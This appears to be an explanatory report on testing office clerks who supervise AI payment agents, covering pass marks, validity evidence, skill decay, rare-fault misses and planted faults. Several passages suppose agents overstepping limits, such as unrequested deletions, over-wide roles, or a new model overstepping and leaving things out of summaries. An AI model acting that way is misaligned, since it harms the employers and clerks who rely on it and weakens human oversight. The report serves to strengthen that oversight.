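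These values are invented, but S is typically large. Peh and colleagues cite research on practical tests in education showing that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they are given. An employer with a limited budget should usually add scenarios before paying for more assessors.

The coefficient describes how well a test ranks people, but whether someone reaches a pass mark also depends on how hard their scenarios are. If clerks take different sets of scenarios, some may pass only because theirs were easier, as the wide spread between tasks in the programming experiment suggests.

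Generalisability analysis describes assessors as a group. *Pilot Instructor Rater Training* recommends the multifacet Rasch model for finding out which assessors are strict, explaining that it gives results for individual instructors, so each can receive feedback, as well as information about the grade sheet and the videos. The model estimates the chance of a given grade from the person's ability, the difficulty of the item and the severity of the assessor.

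Item analysis does a similar job for each fault and needs only a spreadsheet. The employer calculates what share of people caught the fault, and whether those who did well on the rest of the test caught it more often than those who did badly. If strong candidates miss a fault as often as weak ones, the fault may be unclear or the expected answer may be wrong. The NRC's review describes such a case on a written exam. A question from a general question bank asked what a temperature sensor would show if its circuit broke, and the examiners learned after the exam that the sensors at that plant behave differently.

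If most people miss a fault, including the highest scorers, the interface may be to blame. For example, the prompt might show only the last four digits of an account number. The employer should leave that fault out of individual results, so that nobody fails over something hardly anyone could have seen. It should also change the tool and test the fault again, because otherwise the same prompt would go on misleading people at work.

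### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should represent the minimum competence needed to do the job safely. A rule such as "the top 80% pass" doesn't do this, because it passes most people even if all of them are dangerous. In its 2026 guidance, the NRC rejects such pass marks for reactor operators.

The same guidance accepts a pass mark of 80% or more without further justification, because the NRC already uses 80% for existing power reactors. That is a poor reason for an office to adopt the same mark, because 80% is low for a test full of obvious deletions and very high for one where the only cue is a single line in a log.

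The Angoff method takes difficulty into account. A panel of people who know the job imagines a barely competent clerk, and each member estimates the chance that this clerk would catch each fault. The panel averages its estimates for each fault and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

| Fault | Number in the test | Average estimate | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested deletion | 2 | 95% | 1.90 |
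| Role much wider than the job needs | 3 | 85% | 2.55 |
| Wrong account number in the prompt | 3 | 75% | 2.25 |
| Changed account shown only in the log | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Total | 10 | | 7.70 |

In this invented example, the clerk would need to catch eight faults to pass. This pass mark is the score a barely competent clerk would get on average, so such a clerk would have only about a 59% chance of passing. An employer that considers a missed fault much worse than an unnecessary retest can set the mark higher.

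The method's weakness is that it depends on guesses, and the NRC notes that panel members often disagree. Experienced staff may also overestimate how many people would notice something that seems obvious to them, such as the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. It helps to show the panel how many people caught each fault in a trial run, then let them revise their estimates. The panel should still decide what is acceptable, because a low catch rate may mean most staff can't yet use the tools safely.

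Borderline methods use real performances instead of imagined ones. Assessors watch each candidate and, separately from the item scores, judge the overall performance as a clear pass, a clear fail or borderline. The average score of the borderline group becomes the pass mark. If 12 of 60 clerks are borderline and average 7.4 catches, the pass mark is eight, rounded up. A variant uses all 60 results by fitting a line to the scores and overall judgements, and the score on that line at "borderline" becomes the pass mark.

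This approach needs more candidates than a small office has, and it depends on the assessors' overall judgements. The helicopter study suggests asking for those judgements one event at a time.

Wrongful stops and critical deficiencies each need their own limit, whichever method the employer uses. A panel can set the limit on wrongful stops in the same way, by estimating how many harmless controls a barely competent clerk would refuse.

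Employers can also delay the decision when the evidence is weak. In a test with ten faults, they might pass people who catch nine or ten, fail those who catch six or fewer, and test anyone who catches seven or eight on more scenarios. Someone who catches 90% of faults in the long run would fail at the first attempt only about 1% of the time and need the extra scenarios about a quarter of the time. Someone who catches 70% would pass at the first attempt 15% of the time, compared with 38% under a simple pass mark of eight.

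## Whether a pass predicts safe work

An employer who lets a clerk use the payment agent after a simulator test is predicting how that clerk will behave at work. That prediction can be wrong even if the score is accurate, because a clerk who checks every account number during a one-hour test may stop checking by their second week with the real tool.

### Four steps from a test to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, breaks a prediction like this into four inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains how to apply this to simulator tests in medicine. A decision about the clerk depends on the same four inferences.

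| Inference | Evidence for it | What could break it when the job is supervising an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| From performance to score | A tested answer key, trained assessors, complete logs | The log omits a phone call to the supplier |
| From score to other scenarios | Enough varied scenarios, with similar results across them | The clerk faced three injections but no stale source |
| From test to job | A match between people's scores and their real work | Faults are common in the test and rare at work, or an update changes the prompts |
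| From job to decision | Less harm once the employer acts on the scores, at a fair cost to staff | Clerks who fail lose access, and their overloaded colleagues check less |

Cook and Hatala advise testers to state the decision first, list the assumptions behind it, and then test the weakest ones. Researchers often collect whatever evidence is easiest to get instead. Of 417 studies of simulator tests in medicine, 306 compared experienced people with beginners, and 138 of those reported no other evidence. Only 128 of the 417 compared scores with a separate measure. An employer may similarly be tempted to report how closely its assessors agree, because marking already produces that figure, but agreement supports the score and not the prediction that someone who passes will work safely.

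For people who supervise agents, the weakest inference is from how they do on a test to how they will do on the job. The main experiments, such as Anthropic's and Yan's, didn't measure how participants later did in their ordinary work.

The evidence needed also depends on the decision. Cook and Hatala examine a checklist for assessing lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine with a needle. They judge the evidence good enough to let a first-year doctor who passes try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but not to certify a neurologist to do it alone. Likewise, letting a clerk who passes prepare payments for a colleague to release could require much less evidence than letting them release payments alone.

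The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* warns that Kane's approach can become so elaborate that people give up on validity studies. An office can avoid this by writing down the four inferences, the evidence it has for each, and the biggest gap.

### How well simulator scores predict work with patients

Medicine has the most evidence on whether test scores predict performance at work. Across 33 studies up to early 2013, with 1,203 participants, mostly doctors, simulator scores correlated 0.51 with how the same people treated real patients, 0.44 with how long they took, and 0.24 with patients' outcomes. Only five studies measured patients' outcomes, and the 95% confidence interval for that correlation ran from −0.02 to 0.47, so the true correlation could be zero.

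A correlation of 0.51 means that simulator scores account for about a quarter of the variation in behaviour at work. The scores are useful for comparing groups, but they leave a lot of room for error in predicting how any one person will behave. The evidence for testing is also strongest for certain procedural skills, whereas supervising an agent is more like making a diagnosis.

*Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019) examined a task that requires more judgement, resuscitating critically ill patients. Trainee emergency doctors' scores in the simulator had a correlation of 0.63 with their scores in a real emergency department. However, only 17 trainees had enough data, and some had just one assessment at work. The real cases differed from the simulated ones, and trainees could help choose which real cases counted. The trainees also ranged from first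 to fifth year, which tends to raise a correlation because experience improves both scores.

*Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* (2022) found a correlation of 0.51 between simulated assessments and assessments with real patients. Candidates who passed the simulation had about eight times the odds of passing with real patients, although the confidence interval was wide (2.6 to 24). *Do Pre‐Clinical Summative Assessments Predict a Student's Clinical Performance?* (2025) found that dental students' simulator scores predicted their clinical performance in only one of three disciplines, restorative dentistry, which they had also practised most.

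The closest match to a clerk's job comes from a simulator in which emergency doctors decide whether to send injured patients to a specialist trauma centre. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 doctors' decisions in the simulator with their hospital records, measuring sensitivity and response bias separately.

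Doctors transferred a much larger share of trauma patients in the simulator than at work. In the simulator, where half the patients had severe injuries, they transferred 84% of the severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. At work, a typical doctor transferred two of the nine severely injured patients they saw in a year and 15 of the 579 with minor injuries.

A doctor's response bias in the simulator had no detectable relationship to their bias at work. Sensitivity in the simulator didn't correlate with sensitivity at work across the whole group, only among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year. The correlation for those doctors was 0.46, with a wide confidence interval (0.07 to 0.76).

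Mohan and colleagues suggest that the small sample may explain the missing correlations. They had also simplified the simulator so that doctors would decide faster, which may have removed some of the effort that makes doctors less likely to transfer a patient in real life. They conclude that the simulator can't yet replace assessment at work. Similarly, a test full of planted faults may show which clerks can recognise a bad payment, but not which of them will stop one in an ordinary week.

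### What a low score says about one person

Very large studies can link test scores to rare and serious outcomes. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, matched exam results to sanctions by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. Of 17,365 doctors who took a clinical exam with actors as patients, 238 had received a sanction, from a warning up to removal from the register. The sanctioned doctors had scored, on average, 0.8 standard deviations lower than the others.

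The clinical exam distinguished sanctioned doctors from others better than a written exam did, which gives some support for testing what people do as well as what they know. But the dates of exams and sanctions overlapped too much for the researchers to check which usually came first.

Even a doctor with a very low score was unlikely to have a sanction on record. In the researchers' model, the chance was about 4% for a doctor two standard deviations below average, compared with 0.3% for a doctor two standard deviations above.

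The odds of a sanction also fell steadily as scores rose, without levelling off. If the same is true of clerks, no pass mark will divide safe people from unsafe ones. People just above and just below the mark will differ very little, so the employer has to choose how much risk to accept.

### Why accident counts rarely settle the matter

The most direct way to check a test would be to compare the number of accidents among those who passed and those who failed. Airlines tried to justify their teamwork training with accident counts. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990), in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?*, rejected this argument because accidents are so rare that a single crash can change an airline's rate considerably.

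Staff who pass a test can let through most of the seriously harmful actions, even if each of them is less likely to do so than someone who failed. Suppose 800 clerks pass, 200 fail, and all of them keep their access. If 1% of those who passed and 2% of those who failed let through a seriously harmful action each year, the employer should expect eight such events a year in the first group and four in the second.

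In this example, the clerks who failed are twice as risky, but the employer couldn't tell. If the two groups were equally safe, the clerks who failed would still have at least four of the 12 events about one time in five, by chance. Even with twice the risk, their recorded rate would be no higher than that of the clerks who passed in roughly one year in five. The employer would need six or seven years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by then it would be using a different agent.

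Most employers would also take access away from anyone who failed, so there would be no group of failing clerks to compare with those who passed. The remaining clerks would have similar scores, which makes any link between scores and accidents harder to see. Wakeford and colleagues had this problem when they studied a three-part exam for hospital doctors. Among doctors who had taken all three parts, results from the first part did not improve the prediction of sanctions, but they did when the researchers estimated the missing results of doctors who hadn't taken every part.

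When outcomes are known only for people who pass, statistical corrections for the missing data are easy to get wrong. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* describes previously unnoticed flaws in how researchers corrected studies of hiring tests. It is better to collect some outcome data on people who fail than to rely on a correction.

The Australian state of Queensland uses a hazard perception test in which learner drivers respond to video of developing dangers. Learners who fail may still drive for another year, but not in the dark or with friends in the car, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV's page *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?*. Horswill, Hill and Wetton, in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that drivers who failed were 25%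 more likely to crash within a year (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%). The restrictions should have made their driving safer, so that figure may understate how well the test predicts risk.

### Evidence an employer can collect sooner

Near misses are more common than serious events. An example is a payment to the wrong account that someone stops after the clerk approves it but before the bank sends the money. If near misses were ten times as common as serious events and split between the groups in the same way, there would be 80 a year among the clerks who passed and 40 among those who failed. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

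Reports of near misses can mislead, however. Helmreich and colleagues point out that training may make people notice more problems, and so report more, even if their work has improved. A careful clerk who reports every slip could also look worse than a careless one who reports nothing. The employer should therefore count near misses from the payment records where it can, and use reports mainly to learn what happened.

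An audit of logged approvals gives faster results because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong. An auditor could take 20 bank detail changes that each clerk approved last quarter and check how often the clerk opened the supplier's record before approving the change. The auditor shouldn't know the clerks' test scores, or they may look harder for mistakes by people who failed. Opening a record doesn't prove that someone read it, so an audit can show that a clerk has stopped checking but not that a clerk checks well.

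Comparing experts' scores with novices' is quick, but it gives strong evidence mainly when the test fails the comparison. Cook and Hatala imagine a stitching test that measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore students, because they are better at both stitching and sterile technique. If experts don't score higher than novices, the test is probably measuring the wrong thing. For a payment test, the experts should be people who know suppliers and bookkeeping well, since experience with agents made no detectable difference in the programming experiment.

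Comparing groups can also help an employer choose between kinds of test. *Are the General Medical Council's Tests of Competence fair to long standing doctors?* compares 95 doctors under investigation with 376 volunteers. Those under investigation scored 1.53 standard deviations lower on simulated tasks but only 0.21 lower on a knowledge test. The two groups probably differed in other ways, including how anxious they were, but the knowledge test alone would have missed most of the gap.

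The strongest design is a staged roll-out. For three months, everyone who took the test, pass or fail, could use the agent to prepare payments of up to £200, which a colleague then releases. The employer would then compare near misses and audit results between high and low scorers before widening anyone's access. This copies the useful feature of the Queensland scheme, because people who fail keep working under limits and the employer can still see how they do. An employer may want to exclude anyone who did something dangerous in the test, but then it can't learn how well such a mistake predicts real ones.

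Staging can also show whether the testing programme reduces harm, which is the last of Kane's four inferences. Half the offices, chosen at random, could start testing in January and the rest in July, with the same audit in both groups. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* reports an estimated 11% fall in accidents after Britain added a hazard perception test to its driving test. Some of that fall may have happened because learners practised for the test, not because the test kept unsafe drivers off the road. A testing programme could therefore be worthwhile even if individual scores don't predict safe work well. Hospitals have little comparable evidence, as studies linking simulator training to patients' outcomes are mostly small and short, according to *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based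 education* (2026).

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with practical tests as ways to check compliance with the oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A checklist might ask whether the supervisor has had training, whether anyone has told them about automation bias, and whether the tool has a stop button. An employer could use a checklist in place of most practical testing, and an auditor could complete it in an afternoon, but a clerk who approves sixty prompts in a morning without reading them could still pass.

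The alternative is to watch people supervise the system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers could compare different screens, training courses or working conditions to see which helps most. Langer and colleagues accept that this is expensive. The work requires people who can design and interpret experiments, results from one setting may not apply in another, and nobody has established how often to repeat the tests after an update or a change of staff. Some duties also lack a clear right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

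Giving 1,000 clerks a three-hour practical test would take 3,000 working hours, plus the time to write and mark it. An employer can estimate the office's average miss rate by testing a sample of clerks, and needs to test everyone only if it intends to make decisions about each clerk.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For a payment agent, that seems to rely too much on the checklist, because even clear answers can't establish that people notice when to press the stop button. A checklist can still establish that the button exists, and an employer should confirm such things before spending money on a simulator. Small firms may not be able to afford their own experiments, so they would benefit most if vendors or industry groups tested common tools and published the results.

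### What should follow a failed test

Some people who fail will be good at the job. Suppose 800 of 1,000 clerks catch 90% of faults in the long run and the other 200 catch 70%. If passing means catching at least eight of ten faults, about 56 of the better clerks and 123 of the weaker ones would fail. Nearly a third of those who failed would be people the employer should want to keep on the task, and about 77 of the weaker clerks would pass.

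The first response to a fail should therefore be easy to reverse and should depend on what went wrong. Retraining makes sense for a clerk who didn't know where to find the supplier's record or who misread it. The clerk should then take a different set of scenarios, because a better score on the same ones may only show that they remember the answers.

Narrower permissions suit a clerk who handles routine payments well but misses changes to bank details. The employer can stop the clerk's agent from changing supplier records and leave the rest of its access alone. This protects the company straight away, whereas retraining may not work.

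A second approver can cover the period before a retest. If two people each miss 30% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss the same fault only 9% of the time. In practice their mistakes will overlap, since both see the same misleading prompt and the second may relax after seeing the first approval. The second person should check the account number without seeing the first person's decision. Once Article 14 applies, EU law will have a similar rule for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, and organisations generally won't be able to act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately.

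Removing someone from the task is reasonable if they repeatedly miss critical actions in different scenarios after retraining. They need not lose their job, since a clerk can still process invoices without an agent. The employer also has to decide who takes over the approvals. If the remaining clerks get twice as many prompts, the company may be less safe than before.

Anyone who fails should be able to appeal to a person who neither wrote nor marked the test. The person appealing should see the log, the expected answer and the assessor's reasons, and be able to point out any check they made that the log didn't record. If the appeal shows that a scenario was faulty, the employer should correct the results of everyone who took it, whether or not they complained.

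### Employment law

US law allows employers to test ability. But if a test disproportionately excludes people of one race, sex, religion or national origin, an employer facing a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Evidence that scores match performance on the job therefore gives the employer a legal defence. The Act also forbids employers from setting different pass marks for these groups. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects, but the order didn't repeal the statute, and employees can still sue.

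The Americans with Disabilities Act separately requires reasonable accommodations. A clerk who uses a screen reader, for example, needs a simulator that works with it.

No single federal statute covers how employers monitor American staff. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages, with exceptions for consent and some business uses. Several states add other duties. New York, for instance, requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, phone or internet use.

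Like Title VII, EU equality law can prohibit a neutral test that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Under EU law, such a test is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law also requires reasonable accommodation for disabled staff.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the test scores and the approval logs, because both are personal data. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them, and consent will rarely be enough because staff can't easily refuse. The employer must tell staff what it collects and why, keep no more than it needs, and let them see their own data. If it monitors staff systematically, it will often have to formally assess the risks to them first. The GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, so a manager should genuinely review a fail before anyone loses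 access or their job because of it. National law can add requirements, as in Germany, where works councils have a say in technology that can monitor employees' performance.

The AI Act may apply more strictly to AI that marks the test than to the tool staff are tested on. The clerk's payment agent probably isn't high-risk, but an AI system that evaluates workers' performance generally is. Once the postponed rules take effect in December 2027, an employer will have to inform staff and their representatives before using AI to mark the test. The Act already prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. As Langer and colleagues note, it allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue, which can be hard to distinguish from emotions.

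### Does testing blame people for bad tools?

Staff may object that an employer buys a badly designed agent, tests the clerks, and then blames those who can't make it safe. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give this objection some support, warning that organisations can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and that those people may become scapegoats when something goes wrong.

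Results from hospitals also suggest that the setting can matter more than the individual. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), differences between physicians account for 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals account for 12%. An employer that tests only its clerks could therefore overlook a larger source of risk in the workplace itself.

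The objection is right about tests that no one could reasonably pass. According to Gaube and colleagues, supervision can work only if the relevant information is available, noticeable and possible to interpret, and the supervisor has the authority, skill and means to act on it. An employer can check much of this before it tests anyone. It can give a few experienced clerks a scenario, tell them that it contains a fault, and ask them to find and stop the fault with the normal screen in the normal time. If they can't, the tool or the workload needs to change before anyone takes the test.

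If the experienced clerks find the fault once they know it is there, but most staff miss it in the real test, the cause is still uncertain. The employer can then run the scenario with two versions of the prompt, one showing the last four digits of the account and the other showing the old and new numbers side by side. If the share of staff who catch the fault rises from 40% with the first version to 80% with the second, the new prompt has improved detection more than most training could, and the clerks who failed with the old one deserve a retest.

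Testing can give staff the evidence they need to get a bad tool changed. A clerk who approves a wrong payment could use test results to show that, for example, 60% of their colleagues missed the same fault, rather than having only their own word that the prompt was misleading. This protects staff only if the employer shares the results for each fault with them, and if the managers who choose the tool and set its permissions have to respond.

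## How often to test, and whether to warn people

A clerk's habits and the agent's permissions can change after a test, so the employer has to decide when to test again and whether to plant some faults in ordinary work as well as in announced sessions.

### Legal intervals for pilots and reactor operators

The FAA's *Proficiency checks* rule (January 2024 edition) requires a US airline captain to have passed a proficiency check in the relevant type of aircraft within the past 12 months, and to have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six months. Other pilots have longer intervals and can take simulator training instead of a check. Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program can propose different timing.

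US federal regulations require reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and a written exam during each retraining programme, which can last up to 24 months (eCFR, *Licenses*, text current to August 2026). NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) defines "annual" as at least once every calendar year, so an operator could take one test in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months later.

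Both industries also require regular practice. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Line checks* (2024) requires captains to pass an annual check of how they perform their duties.

| | Airline captain | Reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test | Check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course within the past 6 | Once every calendar year |
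| Written exam | Not part of the proficiency check | Once per programme of up to 24 months |
| Minimum practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |

A reactor operator who falls short of the minimum must work at least 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties.

The rules cover changes in equipment as well as the passage of time. The standard retraining programme for reactor operators must keep them informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures. Airlines must keep their training and check material current for each aircraft type and its variations, according to the eCFR.

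The nuclear rules may change. In September, the NRC proposed adding flexibility to the licensing of control-room staff (gHale (2026), *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The first major reactor rule it finalised under the same executive order, in October, covers the use of government test data in licence applications rather than staff licensing (gHale (2026), *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

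### How quickly skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles on what happens when people stop practising. There was almost no loss within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical person did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. Performance fell more on mental tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that depend on speed, so people who check account numbers are likely to be more affected.

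Resuscitation is another skill that people rarely need but must perform well. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to practise CPR every one, three, six or 12 months (*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*). After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the 12-month group. However, only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, against 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, so the monthly figure may be high partly because the keenest participants were the ones who finished.

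Knowledge about computer security can fade within months too. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people's gains on security quizzes had disappeared four to five months after training, and one in which they lasted only a month. In the paper's own trial, staff who had just taken the annual security course fell for fake emails about as often as staff who had taken it a year earlier, most likely because the course had little effect on behaviour in the first place.

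None of these studies quite matches the clerk's situation. A clerk who uses the agent every day won't forget how to open a supplier's record. But because real faults are rare, the clerk gets plenty of practice at approving payments and almost none at stopping them. Pilots rarely face engine failures either, which is a good reason to practise them in a simulator. The clerk may also keep the skill but lose the habit of using it, and research on skill decay doesn't measure that.

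### A proposed schedule for AI tools

A reasonable starting point is a full test once a year and a half-hour session in each of the other three quarters, with new scenarios every time. The annual test follows aviation and nuclear practice, and the short sessions are included because some skills fade within months. Nobody has tested this schedule on people who supervise AI tools.

If the full test takes three hours, each clerk spends four and a half hours a year on testing. With ten planted faults in the full test and three in each short session, a clerk is tested on 19 faults a year. A clerk who catches all 19 probably misses fewer than 15% of such faults.

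Some changes shouldn't wait for the next session.

| What has changed | Who takes a new test | When |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new permission, such as changing bank details | Everyone who will supervise that action | Before anyone switches it on |
| Prompts, logs or sources look different | A sample of staff, then everyone if the catch rate falls | Before the update, or within two weeks if the employer can't delay it |
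| The agent runs on a new model | A sample of staff, on faults the new model tends to make | The same |
| A clerk hasn't used the agent for three months | That clerk | Before working unsupervised |

Testing staff is most important when a tool gains new permissions, because these create new ways to do harm. A clerk who has only supervised an agent that prepares payments has never had to decide whether to let it release one.

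A new model is harder to judge, since the screen may look the same even though the model might overstep in different circumstances or leave different things out of its summaries. Even a better model can cause trouble, because staff who see fewer mistakes may check less.

Vendors update their tools too often for an employer to retest everyone each time, so it has to test a sample. Suppose staff catch 80% of planted faults before an update, and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. It needs results on about 80 faults before the update and 80 after, for example from 20 clerks who face four each time. The faults must be equally hard on both occasions, which the employer can arrange by giving half the clerks set A before the update and set B after it, and the other half the reverse.

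The employer can also check whether its interval is right the way the CPR trial did, by randomly assigning clerks to short sessions every three, six or 12 months and giving them all the same full test at the end of the year. If the three-month group does no better, the extra sessions aren't worth the time.

### People miss more when faults are rare

In a test where a third of the agent's actions are harmful, people will probably catch a larger share of the harmful ones than they would at work, where such actions are rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures much like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

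Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged this in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They suspected that people were pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly out of habit, and found that the effect disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. But in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder pictures of simulated baggage and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

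Professionals are affected too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

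The main cause seems to be a shift in response bias rather than a loss of ability, as Wolfe and colleagues reported in a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. This may explain why Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence when 14 people read sets of chest images in which 2% to 28% had abnormalities. Their measure of accuracy was designed not to depend on where people set their threshold.

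A shift in bias alone can make staff miss many more faults. A clerk with a d' of 2.2 and a neutral threshold (c = 0) stops 86% of faults and 14% of legitimate actions. If faults become rare and the threshold rises to c = 1, the same clerk stops only 54% of faults and 2% of legitimate actions.

Most of this research is about finding objects in pictures, so the percentages may not apply to permission prompts. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested a task closer to office work. People handling a simulated inbox detected malicious emails less accurately when 1% of the messages were malicious than when 20% were.

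In both the browser game and Yan's experiment, at least a third of the actions were harmful, so they probably overstate how often people would catch harmful actions at work. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command and caught a far smaller share, which fits the pattern, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

A test in which faults are as rare as in real work would take too long. If one payment in 1,000 is faulty, a test with ten faults needs 10,000 payments, or about 167 hours at one a minute. It is more practical to keep faults frequent in simulator sessions and plant occasional ones in ordinary work, to see whether staff still stop bad payments when they aren't expecting any.

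### Fictional weapons at the airport

Airports already plant faults in ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message explains that the weapon was fictional, and if the screener misses it, a message says so. The screener can then inspect the real image. Screeners know that the system is running, but not which bag's image it will alter next.

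In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined when it is fair to rank screeners by the share of fictional weapons they catch. They recommend combining results over time, because results from a few images are weak evidence of one person's skill, and using a large library of images that represents the real threats. The difficulty of each image also matters, because a screener may score well by getting easier ones. A gun seen from the side in a half-empty bag, for example, is much easier to spot than one seen end-on behind a laptop.

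A clerk who gets one planted fault a month would have to catch every one for 14 months to show a miss rate below 20%. By then the agent would probably have changed several times. If 100 clerks each get one planted fault a month, the employer can estimate the office's catch rate every month to within about ten percentage points.

Planting one fault a month also keeps faults rare. A clerk who approves 1,000 payments a month, one of them faulty, would see two faulty ones. Planting one every day would make the clerk much more alert than usual, so the employer would be measuring the effect of its own test.

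### What fake phishing emails measure and teach

Many office workers have already taken unannounced tests: simulated phishing emails, which are harmless imitations of messages that trick people into clicking a link, entering a password or opening a dangerous file. Two large trials measured whether these tests, and the training page that usually appears when somebody fails one, make staff safer.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the earlier trial, which researchers at ETH Zurich ran at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Half of the participants saw a training page after they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half did not. Ho and colleagues studied staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, and compared four kinds of training page with an error message that contained no training.

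| | ETH Zurich | UC San Diego Health |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months, 2019–20 | Eight monthly rounds, 2023 |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | 8 |
| Clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Effect of training | 27% more dangerous actions in the trained group | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower |

Training made things worse in one trial and barely better in the other. Lain and colleagues surveyed staff afterwards, and 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

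At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for later fake emails than those who started one and gave up. This may be because conscientious people are more likely both to finish an exercise and to avoid fake emails. But people who finished a page of plain text showed no such advantage, which suggests that the interactive exercise did teach people something.

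The trials were more useful as measurements, provided the researchers compared people who had received the same emails. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about their Outlook password and 30.8% for one about a change in holiday policy. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in June might mistake the difference between the emails for a 17-fold increase in carelessness. Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the email only because a randomly chosen group received the same emails without training.

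A single email was also not enough to identify who needed help. About 10% of staff failed in the first month, but by the eighth month more than half had failed at least once, including hundreds who failed for the first time that month.

A planted payment fault could likewise give a good estimate of how often staff miss such faults but teach them almost nothing, so an employer that wants staff to learn needs a separate plan for that. Everyone should get the explanation, because a clerk who happened to catch this fault may miss the next one. A short debriefing in working time, like the one the trainee doctors had, seems more promising than a page that people can close. During the debriefing, the clerk would find the correct account number.

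Changing the tool may help more than either. In the Zurich trial, staff who saw a short warning above the fake emails took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 in a similar-sized group that saw no warning. A longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion was no better than the short one. The company put the new warnings only on fake emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a test. Even so, the difference between the groups is far larger than any effect of training in either trial.

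### Announced or unannounced

An announced session lets the employer prepare the records, give every clerk the same problem and allow mistakes safely, but the clerks know that something is about to go wrong. Introducing a fault without warning avoids this, but it means deceiving staff, and the employer has much less control over what happens next.

The nuclear industry tends to announce its tests. NRC inspectors give plants notice of their main inspection of operator retraining. They also watch operators in the real control room during busy or risky periods, but don't interfere unless they see a significant safety concern. When a plant uses its real control panel to practise an emergency, the operators discuss what they would do and don't have to move the controls. An employer could similarly have someone sit with a clerk at month-end, though few people click through prompts without reading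 them while someone is watching.

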